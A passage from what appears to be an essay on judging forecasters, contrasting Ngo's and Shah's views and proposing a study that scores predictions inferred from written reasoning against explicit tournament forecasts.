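| How well their past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | No rating |

These ratings are guesses, but they show where Ngo and Shah disagree. Ngo thinks the people who achieve most tend to have strong, coherent views. Shah replies that almost every expert worth considering is coherent, as are many people who are wrong, so coherence doesn't help to choose between them. Neither expects calibration to be strong evidence of a person's impact. Shah uses it because it is easier to check than the alternatives, which is also the best argument for scoring near-term forecasts.

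### Scoring the same people both ways

The most direct way to compare explicit forecasts with predictions inferred from past writing would be to score both for the same people. Arb, Armstrong and Luu graded what writers had published, while the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts that participants gave it. None of them did both, so their results can't show whether someone whose old essays seem to have predicted events well is likely to score well in a forecasting tournament.

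Atanasov and Himmelstein report results from two sets of forecasts in which people explained their reasoning. Those who compared an event with similar past cases were more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), as were those who weighed opposing arguments (0.20 and 0.28). Those who wrote more about the future were slightly less accurate. How a person argues is therefore weak evidence of how accurate they are. But the forecasts were explicit, so nobody had to work out what the writer was predicting, which is the hardest part of reconstructing predictions from past writing.

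The 2022 tournament could be used for a proper test because participants explained their probabilities at length. Researchers could remove the numbers, ask graders who don't know the outcomes to infer each person's predictions from the text, and compare the scores of the inferred predictions with those of the actual forecasts. About 85 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Noise in both sets of scores would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If half the variation in each set came from luck or grading errors, a measured correlation of 0.3 would mean a true one of about 0.6.
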